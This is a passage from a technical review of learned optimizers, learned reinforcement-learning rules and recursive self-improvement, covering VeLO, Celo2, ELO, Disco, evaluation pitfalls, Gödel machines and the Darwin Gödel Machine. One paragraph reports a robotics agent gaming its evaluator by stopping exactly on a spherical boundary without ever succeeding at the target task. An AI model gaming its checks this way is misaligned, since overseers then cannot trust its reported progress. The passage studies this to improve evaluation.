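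Part of this weakness comes from an unusual input, the number of steps the run will take. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) points out that the user must give VeLO this number in advance. VeLO uses it to schedule its step sizes, and the loss typically drops sharply just before the end of the run. When Metz and colleagues continued a finished run, the loss tended to climb slowly.

### Celo: a day on one GPU

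In *Celo*, Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) cut the time needed to train a learned optimizer to 24 hours on a single graphics processor (GPU). They trained it on four tasks, which were to classify images of digits, clothing, house numbers and everyday objects, all reduced to 8×8 pixels. Each task used a network with one hidden layer of 32 units.

Celo was tested on 17 other tasks, including language models, larger image classifiers and the training of another learned optimizer. Each score was the final loss of the best Adam run divided by Celo's final loss, so a score above 1 means that Celo did better. The average of the middle half of the scores was 1.20 for Celo and 1.00 for a smaller version of VeLO trained on the same four tasks. Every test run lasted 2,000 steps, the maximum in meta-training, so these results cover new tasks and larger models but not longer runs.

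Task augmentation accounts for much of Celo's success. In each training run, Moudgil and colleagues rescaled the network's weights by a random factor between 0.001 and 1,000. They compensated for this so that the network initially computed the same function, but its gradients had a very different size. This let them train on four tasks as if they had many more. Without augmentation, Celo's score fell to 1.07.

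Celo also learns in two stages, first an update rule and then a schedule that changes the step size during a run. When Moudgil and colleagues trained the two together, the optimizer overfitted its four tasks and scored only 0.89. They also tested the learned parts separately:

| Update rule | Without the learned schedule | With the learned schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, best learning rate for each task | 1.00 | – |
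| Adam | – | 1.06 |
| Learned rule | 0.99 | 1.20 |

The learned rule alone matched tuned Adam without any tuning. The schedule added 6% to Adam's score but 21% to the learned rule's, so most of the gain required both the learned rule and the schedule.

### Why Celo2 carries further

Celo's learned schedule did not carry over to large models, so Moudgil and colleagues removed it from Celo2. The user chooses the step size, as with Adam. Celo2 trained on the same four image tasks for 4.5 GPU-hours, and its update to a weight matrix is

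$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{O(u)}{\mathrm{rms}\big(O(u)\big)} - \eta\lambda\theta.$$

Here $u$ is the learned network's output for the whole matrix, $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda$ sets the weight decay. rms gives the typical size of a matrix's entries, and $O$ is orthogonalization.

Dividing by the typical size normalizes the learned network's outputs, so if they are all 1,000 times too large on an unfamiliar model, the division cancels the error. Celo2 normalizes its inputs in the same way, so a change in the overall size of the gradients has little effect. Normalization helps on any model, and it leaves the learned network in control of only the pattern of the update within each matrix.

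Orthogonalization evens out that pattern. Any matrix is a sum of simple components with different strengths, and in a typical update a few of them dominate:

$$u = \sum_i s_i\, a_i b_i^\top \quad\longrightarrow\quad O(u) \approx \sum_i a_i b_i^\top.$$

Setting all the strengths $s_i$ to about 1 gives the rarer components as much influence as the others. Celo2 takes this operation from Muon, a hand-designed optimizer from 2024.

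The best step size varies too much between models to be learned from four tiny tasks. Celo2's best step size was 0.000464 on a language model with 30 million parameters and 0.00002 on one with 1.3 billion, which is 23 times smaller. Leaving this choice to the user spares the learned part a difficult extrapolation but requires several trial runs on each new model. AdamW had at least as many trials in these comparisons.

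Celo2 remained stable on the 1.3-billion-parameter model and reached a lower loss than VeLO and the standard optimizer, AdamW. By Moudgil and colleagues' count, that model was a million times larger than Celo2's training tasks. The run took only about 12,000 steps, judging by the amount of data and the batch size. They tested longer training separately, running an image classifier for 50,000 steps, 25 times longer than any run in meta-training. Celo2 again beat AdamW, and it reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps. On three Atari games, VeLO stagnated, while Celo2 roughly matched AdamW.

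### How much does the learned part contribute?

Moudgil and colleagues removed or changed parts of a simpler version, Celo2-base, which uses the learned rule for every weight and has no orthogonalization. They measured the loss on new text for the 30-million-parameter language model, where lower is better:

| Version | Loss |
|---|---|
| Celo2-base | 3.812 |
| Normalizing the output only after meta-training | 3.992 |
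| No normalization of the output | 3.961 |
| 4 units in each hidden layer instead of 8 | 4.128 |
| No task augmentation | 4.417 |

Removing task augmentation raised the loss about four times as much as removing normalization, and normalization helped only if the optimizer had been trained with it. Celo2-base's success therefore depends on both its structure and what the network learned in meta-training.

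A comparison with Muon isolates the effect of the learned rule more precisely. Muon orthogonalizes a running average of the gradients, whereas Celo2 orthogonalizes the output of its learned network. Moudgil and colleagues kept the rest of the update the same and trained a 124-million-parameter language model with each. The final loss was 3.35588 with Celo2 and 3.35636 with Muon. Celo2 was ahead for most of the run, but its lead at the end was less than 0.0005. Without one of the adjustments they borrowed from Muon, Celo2 finished slightly behind, at 3.36785.

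Most of Celo2's ability to train large models therefore seems to come from its hand-built structure. Still, a rule learned from 8×8 images can match one that people developed for much larger models. But Moudgil and colleagues used the small language model to compare versions of the design, so language modeling was not strictly a held-out task.

### ELO: training for longer runs

Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, changed how learned optimizers are trained, not their structure. Meta-training normally starts every run from a new random network. As a result, much of it covers early steps that the optimizer already handles well. Their method, ELO, saves the network at the step where its loss was lowest, before the loss leveled off or rose. The next run resumes from that point with probability 0.8. In tests of this probability,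 a value of 0.1 took meta-training only as far as step 5,153, while 0.9 took it to step 91,221.

An untrained optimizer can make these late stages unstable, so ELO begins by imitating a hand-designed expert. Write $\theta^E$ for the weights after the expert's update and $\theta^O$ for the weights after the learned optimizer's. ELO mixes the two, and it mixes two training losses in the same proportions:

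$$\theta_{\text{next}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta^E + \alpha\,\theta^O, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{meta}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}.$$

The imitation loss measures how much the learned update differs from the expert's in direction and size. As $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1, the expert's influence disappears, and the optimizer can improve on the expert.

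Huang and colleagues applied ELO to Celo2 and to a plain learned optimizer without Celo2's normalized output or orthogonalization. They trained each version on the four 8×8 image tasks, in less than seven GPU-hours, and then used it to train two full-size image classifiers for 50,000 steps on ImageNet:

| Optimizer | Accuracy, convolutional network | Accuracy, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.8% | 74.0% |
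| Plain learned optimizer | 65.3% | 32.1% |
| Plain learned optimizer with ELO | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Celo2 | 75.8% | 75.9% |
| Celo2 with ELO | 76.1% | 76.4% |

On the transformer, Celo2's hand-built structure added about 44 points over the plain optimizer. ELO recovered almost all of that gain without changing the plain optimizer's structure, so better training can replace much of what Celo2 built by hand. But human design still contributes through the expert that ELO imitates. Imitation alone substantially improved the plain optimizer on a language model, and meta-training became unstable when it resumed late in a run without an expert.

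Celo2 with ELO beat tuned AdamW on every task. It also had a lower loss than Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters, but Muon had the lower loss at 1.3 billion. All three models trained for between 18,000 and 20,000 steps, so longer runs cannot explain the reversal. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimizers generalize less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones.

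A second possible reason for the reversal is that Huang and colleagues tuned ELO at the two model sizes where it beat Muon, but not at the size where it lost. They chose the expert by comparing results on the 30-million-parameter model, and the probability of resuming by comparing results on the 124-million-parameter one.

*Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (Choi, Maulana and Jung, 2026) tested much longer runs on small models. Its optimizer stores averages of past gradients from separate periods, with older periods covering more steps. A small network sets each average's weight in the update. Meta-training took 0.87 GPU-hours and used runs of 160 steps.

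On a small language model that fills in missing words, this optimizer stayed stable for 100,000 steps, 625 times the length of its training runs. It finished with a loss of 3.46, compared with 3.81 for Adam. The advantage depended on storing gradients from the whole run. When Choi and colleagues limited the history to 63 steps, as in meta-training, the loss was 3.82.

Adam used its default settings in all of these comparisons, which makes it a weaker baseline than the tuned AdamW in the tests of Celo2 and ELO. Adam also trained the language models' input and output layers, even in the learned optimizer's runs. On another small language model, trained to predict the next word, the learned optimizer lowered the loss only from 4.268 to 4.250. In separate timing tests on that model, a step took 2.3 times as long with the learned optimizer handling every layer as with Adam, so Adam might well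 have finished ahead given the same computing time.

### Learned rules for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a reward may arrive long after the action that led to it, so the learning rule must assign credit to actions as well as change the weights. Human-designed rules often assign credit using a value function, which predicts future reward. A learned rule can replace the value function as well as the weight update.

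*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) learned a reinforcement learning rule from very simple training environments, mostly ones with a small table of possible situations. The outer loop learned both what an agent should predict and how it should learn from the predictions. The resulting rule then trained agents on Atari video games, which are far more complex, and the agents reached superhuman scores on 14 of them. Overall, the rule did worse on Atari than A2C, an established hand-designed method, although it beat A2C on the training environments and a few of the Atari games.

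Transfer to Atari improved as the number of training environments grew. Environments with chains of decisions and delayed rewards helped significantly, probably because delayed rewards are also common in Atari games.

In December 2025, Junhyuk Oh, Gregory Farquhar and other researchers at Google DeepMind published a much larger version of the experiment in *Nature*. According to the abstract in Briefly's *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, they found the rule by meta-learning from the experience of a population of agents in many complex environments. Each agent plays in the inner loop and uses the current rule to update its policy (its way of choosing actions) and its predictions. The outer loop uses the agents' combined experience to improve the rule. Agents then use the finished rule to learn in a new environment. Their weights change as they learn, while the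 Adaptive Agent's do not.

The first version, Disco57, was trained on 57 Atari games. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) reports that it scored 13.86 on those games, higher than any earlier rule. The score is an average over the middle half of the results, on a scale where a human player normally scores 1. It shows that a learned rule can beat hand-designed ones, but it doesn't measure transfer, because the rule was trained on the same games.

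Better evidence of transfer comes from new environments. Google DeepMind's project page, *disco rl*, reports tests of the unchanged rule on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of tasks in three-dimensional worlds. DeepMind also tested it on Crafter, a survival game, and NetHack, a complicated dungeon game. DeepMind describes the discovered rules as better than or competitive with the best existing methods across its benchmarks. These environments differ from Atari in their images, goals and length, so the rule transferred to considerably different tasks.

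Another version, Disco103, was trained on a wider set of environments and was stronger still. That set included ProcGen, so Disco103's ProcGen results don't measure transfer. Crafter and NetHack give a fairer comparison of the two versions. The paper attributes the progress to more varied environments and more computation together, so the contribution of variety alone is uncertain. The 2020 experiment gives clearer evidence about variety, because its results depended on the type of environment as well as the number.

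### Optimizers that train optimizers

Training a learned optimizer is itself an optimization task, so a good learned optimizer could in principle help train its successor. *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020) took a first step by using a finished learned optimizer to train new ones from scratch. A hand-designed optimizer had trained the finished one, which stayed fixed while it trained the others.

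Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, removed the hand-designed optimizer. They gave ten learned optimizers random weights and used them to train one another. About every three hours, they compared two of the optimizers on 100 tasks and kept the better one's weights, along with the optimizer that was training it. Half the time, they then assigned a different one of the ten to do the training. They ran this for ten days on a cluster with 500,000 processor cores.

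At first the optimizers learned slowly or became unstable, because useless optimizers were training them. After several days, they were about as good as Adam with one learning rate for all tasks. As they got better at training other networks, they trained one another faster. By the end, they outperformed even Adam with the best learning rate for each task.

Metz and colleagues report no level at which the improvement stopped. Their comparison used tasks from the training distribution, so it doesn't measure transfer to new kinds of task. Some acceleration was also to be expected, because the initial optimizers could barely train anything. Metz and colleagues did not compare against optimizers trained with Adam throughout, so the experiment doesn't show whether the feedback loop produced better or faster results than ordinary meta-training would have.

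A later attempt did run into a limit. In 2022, Metz and colleagues used their finished optimizer, VeLO, to train a new one with the same design on about 4,000 machines. The loss fell at first, but training became unstable after about 500 steps. The new optimizer matched tuned Adam on more than half of the evaluation tasks and got no better. VeLO also trained an optimizer with an older, simpler design for three days without this instability, but that optimizer did not get past the same level either.

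Metz and colleagues concluded that self-improving optimizers were "currently out of reach" because training an optimizer was too different from VeLO's usual tasks. VeLO's training set included some optimizer-training tasks, but they were a small part of a very broad mixture. The selection process in the 2021 experiment may have helped by discarding optimizers that became unstable, which isn't possible when a single optimizer trains its successor. In 2026, Huang and colleagues still used AdamW to train learned optimizers that outperformed it.

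## What separates a gain that transfers from improvement without limit?

A system improves without limit if its total gains would eventually pass any fixed level as the process continued. Gains can transfer without this. Celo2's update rule carried over to far larger models, although the rule stopped changing when meta-training ended. Metz and colleagues' learned optimizers trained one another without reaching a visible limit, but the optimizer that VeLO trained stalled. Neither experiment could establish whether such a system would improve forever.

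### Five claims about self-improvement

A self-improving system usually works in rounds. In each round, a part called the improver proposes changes, for example by asking a language model to rewrite the system's instructions or code, and the system keeps the changes that pass a test. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement if the changes help the system make further improvements. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) distinguishes five claims about such systems, each of which needs its own evidence. The paper uses "audit" to mean a test that plays no part in guiding the changes.

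| Claim | What it means | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Better product | The final system beats the initial one | An audit of both on held-out tasks, with the same budget and an independent grader |
| Accumulating gains | Performance rises over successive rounds | An audit of the version kept after each round, always on the same tasks |
| Repeatable gains | The process works again from the same start | Audits of at least two independent runs of the whole process |
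| Better improver | A later improver produces better successors than an earlier one | Both improvers run from the same starting system on the same budget, with audits of the results |
| Compounding | The advantage of later improvers grows | The same comparison repeated over a stated period, with the total cost |

A transfer gain supports the claim that the product is better, because it is measured by comparing finished systems on new tasks. An improver that never changes can also produce gains that accumulate and repeat. Only the last two claims concern the improver itself, and even the claim of compounding covers only a stated period. No experiment on the list would establish improvement without limit.

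The claims are also largely independent. An improver can get better during a run even if the gains don't accumulate, and a process can reliably end with a better system even if some rounds make the system worse.

Testing on held-out tasks does not make an audit sound if the grader shares a fault with the test that guided the changes. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe a robotics project in which every new skill had to pass several tests, including one on a held-out task. The evaluator judged reaching movements by a spherical boundary, and the agent learned to stop exactly on the sphere's surface. After 123 rounds, the robot had never succeeded at the project's target task.

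As with meta-learning, the size of a gain depends on the baseline. A researcher who credits a gain to self-improvement should compare it with the gain from using the same budget another way, such as generating many candidates with the initial system and keeping the best one.

### Shrinking gains need not have a ceiling

Suppose a system gains 10 points in its first round, 7 in its second and 4.9 in its third, so that each gain is 70% of the one before. Its total after $n$ rounds is

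$$10 + 7 + 4.9 + \dots = 10\cdot\frac{1-0.7^n}{1-0.7},$$

which approaches 33.3 and never passes it. Now suppose another system's gain is 10 divided by the round number: 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on. These gains also shrink toward zero, but their total has no ceiling. Rounds 3 and 4 together add more than 5 points, as do rounds 5 to 8 and rounds 9 to 16. Every doubling of the number of rounds adds at least 5 points, so the total eventually passes any level.

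| Round | Total when each gain is 70% of the last | Total when each gain is 10 divided by the round number |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27.7 | 22.8 |
| 10 | 32.4 | 29.3 |
| 15 | 33.2 | 33.2 |
| 20 | 33.3 | 36.0 |
| 100 | 33.3 | 51.9 |
| 12,367 | 33.3 | 100.0 |

The second system's total moves ahead only at round 15, by less than a hundredth of a point. Someone who compared the two systems after ten rounds would prefer the first, which has a ceiling. The second system's gain per round becomes larger earlier, in round 7, when it gains 1.4 points and the first gains 1.2. Random variation of even one point in the scores would hide that difference.

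Small differences in how fast the gains shrink can decide whether there is a ceiling. If each gain is 10 points divided by the round number, the total grows without limit. If the round number is first raised to the power 1.1, the total can never exceed about 106 points. In the tenth round, the second system would gain 0.8 points instead of 1.

A short run can show how much a system improved and how quickly its gains fell. It can also rule out any ceiling below the level reached. It can't show whether the gains would add up to a finite total. A longer run can rule out higher ceilings, but no finite run can prove that improvement is unbounded, because progress might stop in the next round. Anyone arguing for unbounded improvement also has to explain where further gains would come from.

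Improvement without limit can be slow. The system whose score has no upper limit takes 12,367 rounds to reach 100 points and about 272 million to reach 200.

### Why a capped score must level off

Many studies measure progress as the percentage of tasks that a system solves. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, point out that such a score must level off. If it starts at $V_0$ and can't exceed $B$, then the gains $\eta_t$ over all rounds satisfy

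$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \eta_t \le B - V_0.$$

A system that starts at 60% can gain at most 40 points. If its score rises in every round, the gains must shrink toward zero, however capable the system becomes.

Suppose a system halves its failure rate each round, from 40% to 20%, 10% and 5%. Its score rises by 20 points, then 10, then 5. But if it works through independent tasks until it fails one, the average number it attempts doubles each round, from 2.5 to 5, 10 and 20. The score levels off because it cannot exceed 100%, so researchers looking for unbounded improvement need a measure without a maximum, such as the length of the tasks a system can complete.

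A system's total improvement grows without bound if every round adds at least some fixed amount. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues conclude that this condition is also necessary, so a system whose gains keep shrinking must level off. That is true of a capped score but not in general. If each round's gain is 10 divided by the round number (10, 5, 3.3 and so on), the gains eventually fall below any fixed minimum, yet their total has no ceiling.

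Many self-improving systems rewrite the code around a language model without changing the model's weights. This code, called the harness or scaffold, controls the model's prompts, tools, memory and search. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that a better harness can extend what such a system achieves, but only up to a limit that the model sets. They state that this limit is an assumption, so their argument doesn't prove that a system with a fixed model must stop improving. However, anyone who expects unlimited progress from the harness alone would have to reject that assumption.

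The cause of a plateau also can't be identified from the plateau alone. When an AI agent repeatedly revised its solutions to 55 real software problems, the gain from each revision shrank toward zero, but the remaining problems were also fewer and harder. In 401 development sessions that used AI, the amount of code changed between saved versions fell steadily, but Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues found the same pattern in 9,395 sessions from before AI coding tools.

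### Making the next improvement easier

A system whose total gains keep rising has not necessarily become better at improving. In *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), Peter Sunehag of Google DeepMind proposes a criterion based on work, which for a computer can mean the number of steps. Under this criterion, a round of self-improvement must meet two conditions. First, the system must help produce its successor, so that altering the system would change how the successor comes about. Second, the successor must be able to make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources.

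Write $w_t(q)$ for the least work with which system $t$ can make a further improvement of size $q$. The "less work" version of the second condition is

$$w_{t+1}(q) < w_t(q).$$

Recursive self-improvement requires each successor in a chain to meet the criterion. Sunehag measures each improvement relative to the system that makes it, because a fixed target gets easier to reach as a system approaches it. A system that scores 79% may need little work to reach 80%, even if it is no better at improving than its predecessor.

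The series 10, 5, 3.3 fails this test even though its total grows without limit, so unbounded improvement doesn't require recursive self-improvement. If every round takes the same work, the system needs 3 rounds to go from 10 points to 20, then 7 more to reach 30, 20 more to reach 40 and 52 more to reach 50, so each gain of 10 points takes more work than the last.

Recursive self-improvement can also be limited. Work is counted in whole steps, so the work needed for an improvement of a given size can't keep falling forever. If it starts at 1,000 steps, it can fall at most 999 times. After that, successors would have to make larger improvements or receive more information about the task to keep meeting the criterion.

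Sunehag gives a small example that meets the criterion over a finite chain. A program searches an unordered catalogue for particular words and sorts the entries into groups as it goes. Later searches can start from groups that earlier ones set aside. After each round, the program can find two more words within a fixed budget, and each round takes less work than the one before. If the first division made in one round is undone, the next round takes as much work as that round did, so the saving comes from the program's own earlier work.

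Progress can speed up without meeting the criterion. If more people and machines work in parallel, improvements can arrive sooner even though each one takes more total work. Growth models of research are meant to capture this possibility. AI can also reduce the human work needed for an improvement while increasing the computation, so Sunehag counts human work and computation separately.

### Novelty without end

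Another kind of unlimited progress concerns what a system produces. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, call a system open-ended if an observer finds its products both novel and learnable. The products might be aircraft designs, mathematical results or successive versions of a game-playing program. Write $\ell(t,T)$ for the observer's expected error in predicting product $T$ after seeing the first $t$ products. The products are novel if, for every $t$ and every later $T$, there is a still later $T'$ with

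$$\ell(t,T') > \ell(t,T).$$

In other words, something harder to predict always lies ahead. The products are learnable if seeing more of them always makes later ones easier to predict:

$$\ell(t',T) < \ell(t,T) \quad \text{whenever } t < t' < T.$$

Random static on a television fails on novelty because an observer who knows how the static is distributed has nothing more to learn. If the television instead keeps switching to unrelated random channels, it fails on learnability, because earlier channels don't help predict later ones.

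Hughes and colleagues call a system infinitely open-ended if it meets both conditions over any length of time, and finitely open-ended if it meets them only up to some time. They put DeepMind's Adaptive Agent in the second group. Its simulated world allows 25 billion variations of a task, and its successive versions kept acquiring new abilities, but the novelty began to level off after about a month of training. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to the limited richness of the tasks and the size of the agent's network. POET, a system that evolves simulated terrains together with agents that cross them, will likewise run out of novelty once its agents can cross every terrain its settings allow.

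Even infinite open-endedness doesn't imply unbounded improvement. The definition requires later products to be harder to predict, but the increases in difficulty can shrink like the gains of 10, 7 and 4.9, so the difficulty may never exceed some limit. A system with a fixed improver can also be open-ended. AlphaGo was trained by a procedure that people had written, yet it kept finding ways to win at Go that surprised human experts and that they could learn from.

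### Accepting changes that don't help

Noisy test scores can make a useless process look successful. Chen, Zhu and Zheng demonstrate this with a model that they call a null loop. The loop scores its initial system and then 99 proposed changes, and accepts a proposal whenever it beats the highest score so far. None of the proposals has any real effect, so the scores differ only by independent random errors. The second score has a one-in-two chance of being the highest so far, the third a one-in-three chance, and so on. The average number of accepted changes is

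$$\frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac1{100} \approx 4.2.$$

This is the series that has no upper limit, apart from a factor of 10 and the missing first term. Given enough proposals, the loop will accept any number of changes while the system gets neither better nor worse. From a thousand useless proposals, it accepts 6.5 on average.

The reported score also rises. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest of 100 scores averages 2.5 standard deviations above the true value. For a system that answers half of 100 test questions correctly, one standard deviation is 5 points, so the loop would report a gain of about 12.5 points. Retesting with new questions and an unbiased grader would show no gain on average.

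Real loops don't match the model exactly. They usually test every candidate on the same questions, so the errors are correlated, and if the errors were identical, the loop would accept no useless changes. But the effect does occur in practice. Of 23 top candidates from Athanor, a self-improving system, 19 scored lower on average in later evaluations than in their first.

Researchers can estimate the false gain by running the same loop with shuffled feedback. They can also use an acceptance rule that accounts for noise. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite experiments in which such a rule cut the share of wrongly accepted changes from as much as 20.7% to zero.

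### A better improver or an easier start?

Even if every gain is real, a single run can't show whether the improver got better. The system and its improver change together, so a later gain may be larger only because the system had reached a point where progress was easier.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng give an example with two states of a system, A and B. Both score zero, but any improver gains 0.1 from A and 0.8 from B. In the run, the earlier improver works on A and the later one on B.

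| | Gain from state A | Gain from state B |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier improver | 0.1 (observed) | 0.8 |
| Later improver | 0.1 | 0.8 (observed) |

The observed gains differ by 0.7, although the improvers are equally good. Matching the scores doesn't help, because A and B already have the same score. Repeating the run doesn't help either if the earlier improver is always given A and the later one is always given B. The opposite error can also occur, because an improver may get better while the gains shrink as the system approaches the highest possible score.

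A swap test resolves this by running both improvers from the same starting system on the same budget and auditing the results. In the example, both would gain 0.1 from A or 0.8 from B, so either test would show that the improvers are equal at that starting system. Since one improver may be better from some starting systems and worse from others, researchers must also specify whether their claim is about one starting system or an average over several.

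MetaRSI is a system that updates its own improver. To test one update, its developers made two copies of a released system and improved one with the original improver and the other with the updated one. On the same budget, the original improver added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2. This is good evidence that the update produced a better improver, but it covers only one update and one starting system.

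STOP is a program that uses a language model to improve code, including its own. Its improved version helped when it ran on GPT-4 but not on the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. A swap test of another system, AIDE², was inconclusive.

Many researchers instead compare a full run in which the improver can change with one in which it stays fixed. This shows whether letting it change helped overall. But the two runs pass through different states, so the comparison doesn't establish that the later improver is better than the original when both start from the same state. Tests that move an improver to a new problem can have a similar flaw. In the Hyperagents project, the part that solves tasks moved along with the improver, so the starting systems differed.

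### What published studies test

A survey by Chen, Zhu and Zheng helps show how often researchers collect this evidence. They searched the preprint server arXiv for titles and abstracts up to October 17, 2026 that mention recursive self-improvement or a close variant. They found 173 records, 106 of which had appeared since the start of September. They read and coded the 114 studies that ran a self-improving loop and evaluated it. In 90 of these, the researchers call their own loop or system recursive self-improvement.

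| Evidence | Studies considered | Studies that reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation on tasks not used for any selection | All 90 | 54 (60%) |
| Audits across rounds | 45 that claim accumulating gains | 27 (60%) |
| Audits of two or more runs of the loop | All 90 | 20 (22%) |
| Swap test on a matched budget | 26 that claim a better improver | 4 (15%) |
| Comparison with another use of the same budget | All 90 | 33 (37%) |

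Most of the studies rely on a single run as their only evidence that the process works. Of the 26 that claim a better improver, 23 report a related comparison, and the proposed method did better in 22 of those. But only 4 compare an earlier and a later improver from the same starting system on a matched budget. Another 3 make the same comparison without stating that the budgets matched, and 7 compare a changing improver with a fixed one. Chen, Zhu and Zheng did not measure how many studies test for compounding.

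The later improver did better in three of the four matched swap tests, and the fourth, of STOP, had a mixed result. One of the three successes, a system called MASS, calls for some caution because models graded many of its gains, and one of the external judges had also generated its practice tasks. Its results were flat on two benchmarks with tests that a computer could run.

The coding is also limited because a language model assisted with the first pass and human coders checked only part of the results. One person independently coded a random sample of 30 studies, and a third reader settled the 177 disagreements, siding with the human coder in 174 of them. In the corrected sample, 45% of the studies that call their loops recursive self-improvement used tasks held out from selection, and 14% audited repeated runs. The corresponding figures in the full census, 60% and 22%, therefore probably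 overstate the strength of the evidence.

The counts of swap tests are more reliable because an independent human coder reviewed every study that claimed a better improver. But the two codings agreed on the type of comparison in only 81% of cases. Because there are only 26 studies, the 95% interval for the share with a matched swap test is also wide, from 6% to 34%.

The search missed work that uses other terms for self-improvement, and researchers may run experiments that they don't report. As a check, Chen, Zhu and Zheng also coded 20 established works, most of which their search had not found. Eight of these claimed a better improver, and only STOP included a matched swap test. The census shows that researchers rarely test the improver properly, but a missing test doesn't mean that the improver failed to get better.

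### The Gödel machine

The best-known theoretical design for unlimited self-rewriting would replace such tests with proof. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) described a system that could rewrite any of its own software, including the part that decides what to rewrite.

A Gödel machine starts with two programs. One interacts with the world and can be any ordinary learning program. The other searches for proofs from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own initial code, what its designers know about the environment, and the machine's goal. The goal is a formula for utility, such as the total reward expected over the rest of the machine's lifetime. The formula can penalize computation, including the time spent looking for proofs.

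The proof searcher looks for a rewrite together with a proof that

$$u(\text{rewrite now}) > u(\text{continue with the present software}).$$

Once it finds such a proof, the machine carries out the rewrite. Keeping the present software includes continuing the search, so the right-hand side already accounts for every better rewrite the searcher might find later. This is the basis of Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem. If the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine carries out has a higher utility than waiting for another one.

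The same proof covers the later rewrites that a change makes possible. An ordinary meta-learner has a fixed outer loop, and improving that loop would require another loop above it. A Gödel machine doesn't need these extra loops, because a single proof searcher can evaluate changes to all of the machine's software, including the searcher itself.

The theorem does not guarantee that the machine will ever find a useful rewrite. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Even with unlimited computing power, the machine must therefore ignore any improvement whose value it can't prove. With limited time and memory, it will also miss some that are provable. The theorem's guarantee also depends on the axioms. If they describe the environment wrongly, a valid proof can justify a harmful change.

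The theorem also doesn't imply that the machine's abilities will keep growing. Schmidhuber points out that in some environments, the machine gets the most reward by repeating one simple action as fast as possible. It might then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. This rewrite would be optimal for the machine's goal but would end its self-improvement.

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) distinguishes a proof that a change raises utility from a proof that the system can now solve a kind of problem it previously lacked the resources to solve.

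Nobody has built a full Gödel machine. In a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, the computer scientist described an implementation as ongoing work. One obstacle is how long the search takes. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries short proof-writing programs first and gives longer ones a smaller share of the time. If there are $K$ possible instructions and the right program is $l$ instructions long, the search can take about $K^l$ times as long as running that program alone. With 10 possible instructions and a program 20 instructions long, the factor is $10^{20}$. A computer that performs a billion steps per second would need about 3,000 years for every step of the right program. The machine could rewrite its searcher to be faster, but it would first have to find a proof that the change was worthwhile.

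AI can now find some proofs about software much more efficiently. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), AI agents rewrite programs and prove the new versions correct in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. One agent's rewrite of a program that finds the longest increasing sequence in a list ran more than 4,000 times faster than the original. The proof was still the hard part, and a failed proof does not show whether the rewrite is wrong or the proof is incomplete.

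Those proofs establish that a faster program gives the right answers. A Gödel machine would have to prove that a change to itself raises its expected reward for the rest of its run. That proof requires a formal description of the machine's environment and goal, which is much harder to provide for the real world than for a short program.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with statistical evidence. Its system separates proposing changes from confirming them, and it limits the total risk of accepting bad changes over a run. This addresses the problem in the null loop, but the guarantee is weaker than a proof. Stricter limits also make the system reject more useful changes. Wu and colleagues tested it only in numerical and synthetic experiments.

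*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) argues that replacing proofs with test-based search doesn't remove the theoretical limits if the part that proposes changes can adapt to the evaluator. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses this kind of search, rewriting its own code without proofs and evaluating the new versions on benchmarks.

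## Do agents that rewrite their own code keep improving?

Several agents that rewrite their own code have improved over dozens of rounds, and some of their gains carried over to tasks that weren't used in the process. But most of the improvement tended to come early, and there is much less evidence that the agents also got better at improving themselves.

In each round, a language model reads the current harness and earlier test results, then proposes a change, such as a new editing tool or a different way to search for solutions. If the changed version does well enough on a set of tasks, it replaces the old one or joins an archive that later rounds can build on. The language model's weights, the tasks and the evaluator usually stay fixed, unlike in systems that train a model on its own output.

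### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) began with a simple coding agent that could run commands and edit files. In each round, their system chooses a parent from an archive, favoring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at coding tasks, picks a feature to add and writes it into its own code. The system tests the new agent and keeps it if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. Weak agents can be useful later; the best agent on one benchmark had two ancestors that scored below their own parents.

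After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, compared with 20% for the initial agent. On Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks that guided selection, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, which consists mostly of other tasks.

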